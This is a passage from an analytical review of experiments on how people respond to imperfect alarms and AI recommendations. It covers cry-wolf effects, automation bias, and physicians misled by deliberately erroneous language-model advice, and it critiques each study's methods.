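Dixon and colleagues tested this prediction with 32 students, in a study that circulated as a technical report before appearing in a journal in 2007. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Two numbers above it gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation, and both changed every 30 seconds, so participants had to do mental arithmetic to tell whether the needle was out of range. The needle went out of range in half of the 80 scored trials.

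One group of eight had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid signalled all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. The experimenters told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
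|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all trials (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time after a true alarm (seconds) | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

(The text of the technical report gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, which contradicts its own statement that the perfect aid improved tracking.)

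Misses had the predicted effect. When the miss-prone aid sounded, participants always agreed with it and responded as fast as the group with the perfect aid, so the misses did not reduce their compliance. While it was silent, they watched the gauge themselves. They caught 95% of the failures it missed, but their tracking got worse.

False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance. Participants took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as the group with the perfect aid. This cry-wolf effect took the form of delay, since participants still reported 93% of the failures that the aid signalled. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms, or about 11 per person, presumably because the gauge was so hard to check. Even in trials without an alarm, their tracking was about 1.9 standard deviations worse than the perfect-aid group's, although the aid never missed a failure.

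Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. The evidence is fairly strong for the monitoring task, where sensitivity was about 1.6 standard deviations lower with false alarms than with misses. Tracking was also worse with false alarms, by about 0.7 standard deviations, but that difference could easily be due to chance because the groups had only eight and seven people, after the researchers excluded one very poor performer.

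Both imperfect aids were also very poor. If perfect scores are adjusted as Dixon and colleagues adjusted their participants' scores, each aid had a d′ of about 1.4, less than half that of the students working alone. On average, the two groups with these aids did worse than the group with no aid. Because the experiment compared two kinds of bad alarm, it can't show which errors a designer should prefer in a good one.

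Earlier work pointed the same way, but less clearly. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens had participants fly a simulated drone, search for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems. More misses affected only reliance. More false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, but the measures were too insensitive to confirm this. In a follow-up with eye tracking, frequent false alarms drew people's eyes toward the gauges and away from their other tasks.

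### Why false alarms might lower reliance too

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations, the first of which is interruption. The aid that gave false alarms sounded in 72 of 80 trials, while the aid that missed events sounded in only 8, and sudden sounds pull attention away from what a person is doing. An experiment that gave both groups the same number of sounds could test this.

Another possibility is that false alarms are easier to notice. A person who checks a false alarm discovers the error at once, but may never learn about a miss. If people keep one overall impression of how good the machine is, the errors they notice will damage it most, and they will then distrust the machine's silence as well as its alarms. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with a single overall impression, in which case compliance and reliance would not be separate processes.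 In their experiment, however, the screen flashed red after every wrong answer, which helped participants somewhat in noticing misses.

The third explanation is that people look at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm quickly. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because responses were slower with false alarms, but people could prepare for an alarm and still need a long time to check it. An alarm came in nine trials out of ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so preparing for it would have been sensible. Doing so wouldn't mean that people distrusted the silence. Tracking error shows that people's attention left the tracking task but not why, so the experiment may overstate the loss of reliance in Meyer's sense.

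The effect of a false alarm may also depend on whether the user can see what triggered it. In driving research, an alarm is "unnecessary" if no danger follows but the driver can see why the system reacted, for example because a car ahead braked and then moved off. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite several studies in which unnecessary alarms reduced compliance less than alarms with no apparent cause, a difference that a count of false alarms would not show.

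### How misses shift attention

Eye tracking measures reliance more directly than tracking error does. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, gave 65 engineering students a flight simulation in which they did a tracking task, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges. Four of the five groups had a red light that warned of gauge malfunctions. The light never gave a false alarm, but it missed one, two, four or five of every 16 malfunctions, depending on the group.

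Onnasch and colleagues define reliability as the share of malfunctions that an alarm signalled, which was 93.75%, 87.5%, 75% and 68.75% for these alarms. By that definition, the miss-prone aid used by Dixon and colleagues would be 20% reliable rather than 60%, because the 60% also counts normal trials in which the aid correctly stayed silent. Reliability figures from different experiments are often not comparable because their definitions differ in this way.

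With the two best alarms, participants spent little time looking at the gauges, and this hardly changed over three ten-minute blocks. With the worst alarm, they looked at the gauges more and more, much like the group that had no alarm. This agrees with the prediction that misses lower reliance, and it happened at a reliability close to 70%, the level below which aids stop being useful, according to a pooled analysis of earlier studies. The extra watching helped participants detect malfunctions, and by the third block all four alarm groups were detecting about the same share. But it hurt their performance on the tracking task. The group with the worst alarm began with the lowest tracking error of all the groups, but was the only one whose tracking then got worse.

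People with good alarms may also have watched too little. Participants caught 75% of the malfunctions that the worst alarm missed, but only 51% of those that the best one missed. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 51% figure is very uncertain because the best alarm missed only three malfunctions per person in the whole experiment.

### When a lower threshold helped

A designer who wants fewer misses from an ordinary alarm system has to accept more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe studied this tradeoff in their two cockpit experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor inside a rectangle, which stood in for flying the aircraft, while a traffic display in the corner showed a new aircraft every ten seconds. They clicked on any aircraft they judged would come too close. The first experiment used the balanced alert, with as many misses as false alarms,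 and the second used the alert with the lower threshold.

The pilots did better with the alert that gave more false alarms. Their sensitivity to conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment, and their tracking error was 11% lower. The tracking result suggests that fewer misses freed more attention than the extra interruptions took up. The cry-wolf effect was weak. Pilots responded about a second later with the lower threshold when the tracking was easy, but overall response times did not differ reliably. Wickens and Colcombe found from response times to the simple two-level alert that both compliance and reliance had risen.

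The improvement in the pilots' sensitivity is suspiciously large, because the second alert was only slightly more sensitive than the first (1.54 compared with 1.33). Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why the pilots improved so much more than the alert did. Slower responses may have helped, because the paths of two aircraft become easier to judge as they approach each other. Different pilots took part in the two experiments, so an unnoticed difference between the groups may also have contributed.

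The alarms in this study were very different from those used by Dixon and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. About 72% of the lower-threshold cockpit alerts were true, compared with 56% of the alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment, and the lower-threshold system caught more conflicts than the one it replaced. Wickens and Colcombe also had no truly miss-prone condition, because their first system produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms. They recommend low thresholds, but warn against extending this advice to systems in which most alarms are false. The two studies suggest that extra false alarms are worth accepting while most alarms are still true and each reduction in misses is large, but neither shows at what point the extra false alarms outweigh the benefit of fewer misses.

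The difficulty of the task also matters. In the simulated drone search by Wickens and colleagues, the targets were very hard to find, and an aid that was only 60% reliable still improved performance. In the gauge experiment, aids that were 60% reliable made performance worse, but the students were good at that task without help. An aid should therefore be judged against what its user can do alone, which also follows from the formulas for combined sensitivity.

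Wickens and colleagues also told participants which task to put first. These instructions had a larger effect when the aid was miss-prone, probably because its users had to decide for themselves how much to watch. When the aid was prone to false alarms, directing attention to it lowered the combined performance of person and machine. If that holds elsewhere, telling operators to pay more attention to an alarm will not remedy its false alarms. The simple theory of compliance and reliance explained only part of the threshold's effects in this study.

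### Alarms that people copied or ignored

The cry-wolf effect presumably depends on people recognising false alarms as false. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people, nearly all students, to find mines in sonar pictures of the seabed. Software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It gave false alarms in 12% of the pictures without a mine at one setting and 24% at the other, which had correspondingly fewer misses. Its sensitivity (a d′ of 2.0) and share of correct answers (83%) were the same at both settings. Every participant used both settings, but the experimenters told only half of them about the false alarm rates.

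Participants who didn't know the rates became slightly more willing to report a mine when the software gave more false alarms, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Those who knew the rates behaved almost the same at both settings. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the uninformed group copied the software's tendencies, a form of automation bias.

The likely reason is that participants got no feedback during the experiment and had little experience with sonar pictures, so they often could not tell a false alarm from a hit. Most of the boxes were also correct, about 87% at the lower setting and 79% at the higher one. This result is compatible with the idea that false alarms do harm because people notice them, but it means that uncorrected false alarms can also cause errors by leading people to see targets that aren't there.

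The software also did not help. Participants judged 84% of pictures correctly in their second block without it, and 81% and 82% with it. At the higher false alarm rate, their sensitivity was significantly worse than when they worked alone. Informing them raised their trust but did not significantly improve their performance.

Song and Wolfe found a case where people seemed to ignore an alarm even though it was usually right. They showed drivers dashcam clips one to five seconds long, with beeps that warned of hazards such as a car pulling out. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers had to say whether it was on the left or the right. There were no false alarms, but a fifth of the clips in the main block had no beep. Drivers responded faster whenever there was a beep, even if it came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. When the beep came half a second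 before the hazard, they were about 0.4 seconds faster than with no warnings, but about 3 percentage points less accurate.

The second experiment added clips without hazards, and therefore false alarms. For half of its 48 drivers, the beep correctly reflected the presence or absence of a hazard in 80% of clips. For the other half it did so in 50%, so it carried no information. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beep than without it. A statistical comparison favoured "no effect" over an effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy. However, drivers were quicker to answer that a clip contained no hazard if the beep had sounded.

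As expected, false alarms reduced the use of the warnings. But people did not make more use of a beep that was right four times in five than of a random one, although earlier studies had found that people use more accurate warnings more. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may react to the number of false alarms as well as their rate. Even the more accurate beep gave 20 false alarms in a session, whereas the simulator studies in which drivers kept responding to imperfect warnings had eight or fewer.

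The two experiments differed in more than false alarms. In the second, hazards appeared in half of the clips instead of all of them, and drivers had to decide whether there was a hazard before saying where it was. In the first experiment, drivers could safely treat a beep as a signal to answer. Drivers in the second experiment were already about 93% accurate in locating hazards, so a warning could do little to improve their accuracy. The finding may not apply to distracted or tired drivers.

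### Good alarms that people underuse

People can also give too little weight to an alarm that is better than they are. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer asked 80 students to classify products as good or faulty by the lengths of bars on a screen. Working alone, the students had a d′ of 1.79. Half then got an alarm that was right 90% of the time (d′ of 2.6), and the others got one that was right 70% of the time (d′ of 1.05).

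Students with the good alarm reached a d′ of 2.0, not reliably better than working alone, although they could have reached 2.6 by following it every time. When the screen told them after each decision whether they had been right, they reached 2.48. For people with no bias toward either answer, these figures correspond to about 81% correct decisions alone, 84% with the alarm, 89% with the alarm and feedback, and 90% for the alarm by itself. Feedback therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the students still did no better than the alarm by itself.

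Overconfidence doesn't explain these results well. On a five-point scale, the students did rate their confidence in their own decisions (3.48) above their trust in the good alarm (3.35), although the alarm was far more accurate. But confidence did not predict how much a student used the alarm, and trust predicted it only weakly, with a correlation of 0.31. Overconfidence also can't explain why the students used the poor alarm enough to bring their d′ down to 1.6, with or without feedback.

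Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the alarm as a teammate, and so feel they should contribute something even when the alarm is more accurate than they are, and take some of its advice even when it is less accurate. This would explain both results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

In theory, even a weak second source can help, although Wiczorek and Meyer also say that the students should have ignored the poor alarm. If the alarm's errors were independent of the students' own, the formula from Sorkin and Dai gives an upper limit of about 2.07 for the team, above the 1.79 that students achieved alone. A yes/no alarm could not provide all of that improvement, but ideal use of it would never reduce the number of correct decisions. The students' main problem may have been that they followed the poor alarm in the wrong cases, rather than that they used it at all. Experiments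 on wrong recommendations examine such choices in more detail.

### Showing how likely an alarm is to be true

If people misjudge alarms, designers could show them how strong the evidence for each alarm is, for example with a graded alarm (also called a likelihood alarm), which has different signals for strong and weak evidence. In both cockpit experiments, Wickens and Colcombe added a middle level, either an amber border or a voice saying "traffic", for aircraft that would pass at about the limit of safe distance. It brought no general benefit, and in the first experiment it made tracking about 7% worse. One reason may be that the middle level was not very informative. With the balanced threshold, only 10 of the 21 aircraft that triggered it were real conflicts. An earlier experiment by Sorkin and two colleagues found that graded alarms improved responses to the alarm when the tracking task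 was difficult, so graded alarms may still work with more informative levels.

Another way is to give people a number that describes the detector. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three such numbers for the same detector. Sixty university students steered a simulated group of drones and looked for people in photographs from the drones. Each task had its own display. Participants could see only one display at a time, and each switch took half a second. A threat was present in 30% of trials, and a detector called out "Danger" when it registered one. Every participant used a weaker detector (d′ of 1.5) and a better one (d′ of 3).

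One group learned the detector's predictive values, meaning how often its alarms and its silences were correct. For the weaker detector these were 54% and 92%. A second group learned the detector's overall share of correct responses, 74%. The third learned the hit rate, 87%, and the share of threat-free trials in which the detector stayed silent, 69%. Reliance here means the share of trials without an alarm in which participants neither reported a threat nor opened the photographs.

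| What participants learned | Reliance, weaker detector | Reliance, better detector | Total score out of 15, weaker | Total score out of 15, better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall share correct | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

Predictive values led to the most reliance. The group given these values and the group told how often the automation was correct overall both earned higher total scores than the third group. They did better on the tracking task because they spent less time on needless checks. Compliance and threat detection accuracy did not differ reliably between groups. Du and colleagues attribute the third group's poor results to the difficulty of applying Bayes' rule. Hit rates are of little use without the base rate, which the experimenters did not disclose. The false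 alarm rates that Knocton and colleagues gave their informed group have the same weakness.

This is good evidence that designers should give predictive values rather than hit rates, but it doesn't show that giving a number is better than giving none, because every group received one. Du and colleagues overstate how close the first group came to ideal behaviour. They treat 92% as the best level of reliance for a detector whose silence is right 92% of the time. But participants couldn't tell the silent trials apart without looking, so the best level of reliance was 0% if checking was worth the time and 100% if it wasn't.

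### What students, short sessions and frequent events leave unknown

Nearly all of these participants were students, and even the pilots were still in training. Wiczorek and Meyer expect the basic mechanisms to be the same in professionals. That may be true of how a sudden sound interrupts other work, but it is less likely where the result depends on skill. Trained sonar operators would recognise as false many of the alarms that Knocton's participants took for mines, so they might show the ordinary cry-wolf effect instead of its reverse.

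Sessions lasted from about half an hour to a few hours. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, people with the worst alarm were still changing where they looked in the final ten minutes, so their eventual habits are unknown. Short sessions also keep people alert. Song and Wolfe point out that attention declines on long drives, so a warning that doesn't help an attentive viewer of five-second clips might help a driver whose mind has wandered. Laboratory results could therefore understate both the benefits of alarms and the damage from false ones.

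The most serious problem with these experiments is probably that events were so frequent. They occurred in 30% to 58% of cases in most of the experiments, and in every clip of Song and Wolfe's first experiment. The better detector in the study by Du and colleagues caught 93% of threats and gave false alarms in 11% of the other trials, so 78% of its alarms were true. If only one case in 1,000 contained a threat, less than 1% of its alarms would be true. None of these experiments tested how people respond to alarms that are wrong more than 99 times in 100, and the one-second delays seen in the laboratory are a poor basis for predicting it.

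When events are rare, false alarms are also further apart. Song and Wolfe suggest that people stop responding after a certain number of false alarms. If so, 20 in an hour might be enough. At one a week, 20 would take nearly five months, and people would have time to forget them or hear a few true alarms in between. Experiments this short cannot show whether the effect would be the same.

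## Experiments with wrong recommendations

Researchers who study wrong recommendations usually plant the errors, as they do with alarms, and make evidence against the advice available to participants, so they could detect the errors. The experiments may compare people given wrong advice with people given correct advice, with people given no advice, or with the same people just before they saw the advice. Only the last two comparisons can show that the advice made decisions worse than they would have been without a machine.

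### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Others had only the instruments. In an omission error, the person fails to respond to an event because the aid did not point it out. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's recommendation even though their training and the other instruments contradict it. In Meyer's terms, omission errors come from too much reliance and commission errors from too much compliance.

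The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and participants without it did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid, and that their response rate was much lower than that of the students who flew on instruments alone. Skitka's report to NASA on this research, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compared performance on the same events with and without the aid and concluded that the omission errors came from having the aid, not from a general tendency toward complacency. The aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so whether it was worth having would depend on how often it failed.

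A person can make a commission error by not checking the other evidence, by checking it and discounting it, or by looking at it without taking it in. They may then misremember the evidence, which can hide the mistake from them. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays, some "remembered" supporting cues that had not been there. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the link may come from differences between pilots that an airline can't easily change.

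Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested whether software errors do more harm when the software recommends decisions than when it only provides information. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, 18 participants did a "sensor to shooter" task, in which they chose which of their own units should engage which enemy target. One version of the software organised the relevant information, and three others also recommended choices, with varying degrees of detail. When the software was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more with all three recommending versions than with the information-only version. When it was right only 60% of the time, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds. A likely reason is that people who are given only information still have to compare the options, and may notice an error as they do. A recommendation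 lets them skip that comparison, and they are more inclined to skip it if the recommendations are usually good.

### Physicians with planted diagnostic errors

Medical researchers have since used the same method with language models. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the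 proposed next steps. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a raw difference of 11.6 percentage points. The trial's reported difference is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) because it was adjusted with a statistical model, which estimated what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in the characteristics included in the model. With 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily give one group an advantage. When an adjustment widens the gap, it usually means that the group with flawed advice had a small advantage, which hid part of the harm. The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, and adjustment widened this gap too, from 14.4 points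 to 18.3.

Both figures probably understate the harm done by a single wrong recommendation, because they average over all six cases and only three included wrong advice. If the group given wrong advice did as well as the other group on the remaining three cases, its top diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Its physicians would then have misdiagnosed those cases about four times as often as colleagues with good advice.

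Good advice may account for part of this gap by raising scores. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have scored on their own. If they would have scored 78%, for example, good advice raised scores by about seven points and flawed advice lowered them by about five.

### Whether the machine itself matters

Zwaan and colleagues object that inaccurate information from any source would have this effect. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same wrong diagnoses from a colleague or a textbook.

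Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) provide some evidence for the objection. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, they gave physicians false classifications of patients and said that an AI had produced them. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues had published nearly the same experiments with anonymous internet users, without mentioning AI in the classification. The false labels misled both groups in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the studies differed in their participants as well as in how they described the labels, but it suggests that false labels can mislead people even when they aren't attributed to an AI.

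The objection is therefore probably right about commission errors, at least in that these trials have not shown that physicians believe a machine's error more readily than a person's. It applies less well to omission errors, which depend on someone handing over the job of watching. Skitka's participants missed events because they had an aid, not because anyone had told them something false. But a human lookout might have had the same effect.

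The objection matters little to a hospital deciding whether to introduce a language model. The hospital needs to know whether its physicians will catch the model's errors, and the trained physicians in Qazi's experiment often missed them.

### Errors that the reviewer can check

Reviewers caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes in a study of debt collection cases. When a defendant in an American civil case doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the plaintiff, but it must first check that the plaintiff's documents meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for this work with the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where staff have about four minutes per case. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the exact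 quotation or table in the case file that supports its answer.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without it, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
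| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The team was more accurate than either partner alone on six of the seven requirements. Its advantage over the assistant was at most about three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not find it statistically significant. The evidence that the assistant helped the students is much stronger than the evidence that they improved on its accuracy.

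The students also followed some of the assistant's mistakes. On the requirements it got wrong, students who worked without it were correct slightly more often, so the assistant caused some errors. These losses were small compared with the gains from its correct recommendations, since it was wrong on only about 7% of requirements.

The citations may explain why the student reviewers caught so many errors. A student who doubts a recommendation about the last payment can check the date on the cited page instead of searching a file that averages 55 pages. But every student with the assistant saw the citations, so the study can't separate their effect from that of the recommendations. Citations also help more with false statements than with oversights, because a quotation can support the assistant's answer while another page in the file contradicts it.

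Other kinds of explanation have worked less well. In a trial described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of hospital patients with acute breathing problems. Systematically biased AI recommendations made the clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's output did not remove the effect, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its review of such trials. Such pictures can show which part of a scan influenced the model but not whether the patient has pneumonia, so they give an unsure clinician little that could expose an error.

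### Judging before seeing the advice

People might be safer committing to their own answer before seeing advice, if advice misleads them by shaping how they see the evidence. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with a machine that got steadily worse, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

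The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the final block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The others heard the sound, gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise theirs.

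Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it, as the judge-first group's unassisted answers show. Those answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness and harder recordings can't explain much of the decline. This experiment gives better evidence of harm than Qazi's trial because it compares people's final answers with what they had thought just before.

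Judging first did not help. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, the judge-first group was right in 52% of cases and the AI-first group in 65%. There were only two possible answers, so the judge-first group agreed with the AI's wrong recommendation almost half of the time. Judging first may have reduced accuracy, but the 12.5-point difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it.

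Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

Participants who judged first, at least, should have been able to notice the change in the AI's accuracy. A person who is right about 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two recordings in ten. With the actual AI, they would have disagreed on about three of the first ten, four or five of the next ten, five of the third ten and eight of the last ten. The early change is hard to detect in so few recordings, especially as nobody told participants the correct answers during the task, but eight disagreements in ten is a much clearer sign.

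The advertised accuracy may explain why people drew the wrong conclusion from these disagreements. Someone who is right 80% of the time and believes the machine is right 96% of the time should put the odds at 6 to 1 in the machine's favour when they disagree, so switching to its answer is reasonable. Judging first lets people notice a disagreement, but they still can't tell who is right. In the judge-first group, confidence fell across the blocks even before the AI's answer appeared, although accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants came to doubt themselves instead of the AI. They also say that confidence fell faster than trust, but they base this on when each decline became statistically detectable. Trust and post-advice confidence both fell by about 0.35 points on five-point scales, and trust ratings varied much more from person to person, which makes a decline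 harder to detect.

Other research supports having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu reports that people deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first, and that explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians who saw them first. But a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion.

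These results are compatible if an independent judgement protects people only when they have grounds to defend it. A physician with a written case can recheck the symptoms and test results to see which diagnosis fits better, whereas Schlicker's participants could only replay the recording. On average they rated their skill at listening to hearts as 3 out of 5, and nearly half reported no professional experience.

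### Telling people how accurate the advice is

A general accuracy figure can therefore do harm when the machine's accuracy falls below it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific cue in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This time all 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group was also told how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, and saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating and the traffic light were based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

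The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit might be very small or about as large as the harm in the first trial. The two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, so comparing their results doesn't show how much of that harm the cues would undo.

The group received both the general figure and the case-by-case rating, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. The rating seems more likely, since only it could distinguish the three flawed recommendations from the three sound ones. If so, the physicians improved partly because they had a second machine's opinion, not only because they paid closer attention.

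The cue may work less well on real errors. The researchers had deliberately inserted the errors in the experiment, so the models behind the traffic light had no particular reason to make the same ones. But if a rare disease misleads ChatGPT, it may well mislead three other models that learned from similar texts. The wrong recommendation would then get a green light, which could be worse than no light. In their model, Kong and colleagues warn about redundant evidence of this kind.

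A machine can also withhold advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding advice reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives. Perhaps clinicians took the absence of advice as a sign of nothing to find. If so, the approach replaced commission errors with omission errors.

### When outcomes contradict the machine

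Feedback should help people discover that advice is wrong. In Wiczorek and Meyer's product inspection experiment, students used a good alarm much better once they saw after each decision whether they had been right. Physicians in the two experiments by Vinas and colleagues also got information after every decision, but they learned much less from it.

The 105 physicians in the first experiment and 118 in the second decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but these labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient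 had recovered, and at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Patients given the drug | Expected recoveries, all patients | Average rating of effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 65% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 48% | 51 | 50 |
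| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

(The expected recoveries follow from the recovery rates and the share of patients treated.)

With the working drug, the physicians' choices made the false labels look true. They withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, most of whom stayed ill, so fewer patients in that group recovered. Anyone who compared the groups without accounting for treatment would have concluded that the AI was right. Withholding the drug prevented between six and seven recoveries among those 30 patients.

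This can't explain the second experiment, in which patients recovered equally often whatever the physician did. The physicians treated so many of the "highly sensitive" patients that only six or seven remained untreated, too few for a good comparison. But they treated about 11 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, both with the same expected recovery rate, and still rated the drug at 47 out of 100 for that group. Part of this error did not come from the AI, because people often believe that a useless treatment works if most patients recover anyway. Only the difference of about 20 points between the two groups is due to the labels.

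The feedback in these experiments was harder to use than in Wiczorek and Meyer's, where a message told participants that a decision was wrong. Like most feedback in medicine, a patient's recovery didn't directly show whether a decision was right, because the patient might have recovered without the drug. To discover that the labels were false, physicians had to compare recovery rates with and without treatment in both groups.

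Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and might have assumed that someone had validated it. That would justify following the labels for the first few patients, but it doesn't explain the ratings after 60 patients. The physicians' general attitudes to AI, and how reliable they thought this one was, did not reliably predict how they used the drug in the first experiment. The experimenters recruited participants through an online survey platform and relied on their word that they were doctors.

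People do respond to errors they cannot overlook. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed in one, three or five attempts, and participants saw each failure and then a summary. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

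If participants expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the version. Between the best and worst versions, bids fell by only six cents, while the tool's value fell by 20. People with the best tool seem to have undervalued it most, although some may have bid low because they doubted their ability to write a good description or disliked the risk of losing money.

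The experiment also tested whether it matters which tasks the tool fails at. Modern AI can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, a pattern called the "jagged frontier". Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones. Average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more, and in an exploratory analysis they also lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Bids measure willingness to use a tool before seeing its output, so this experiment did not test whether people would spot a faulty diagram.

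### The reviewer's own skill

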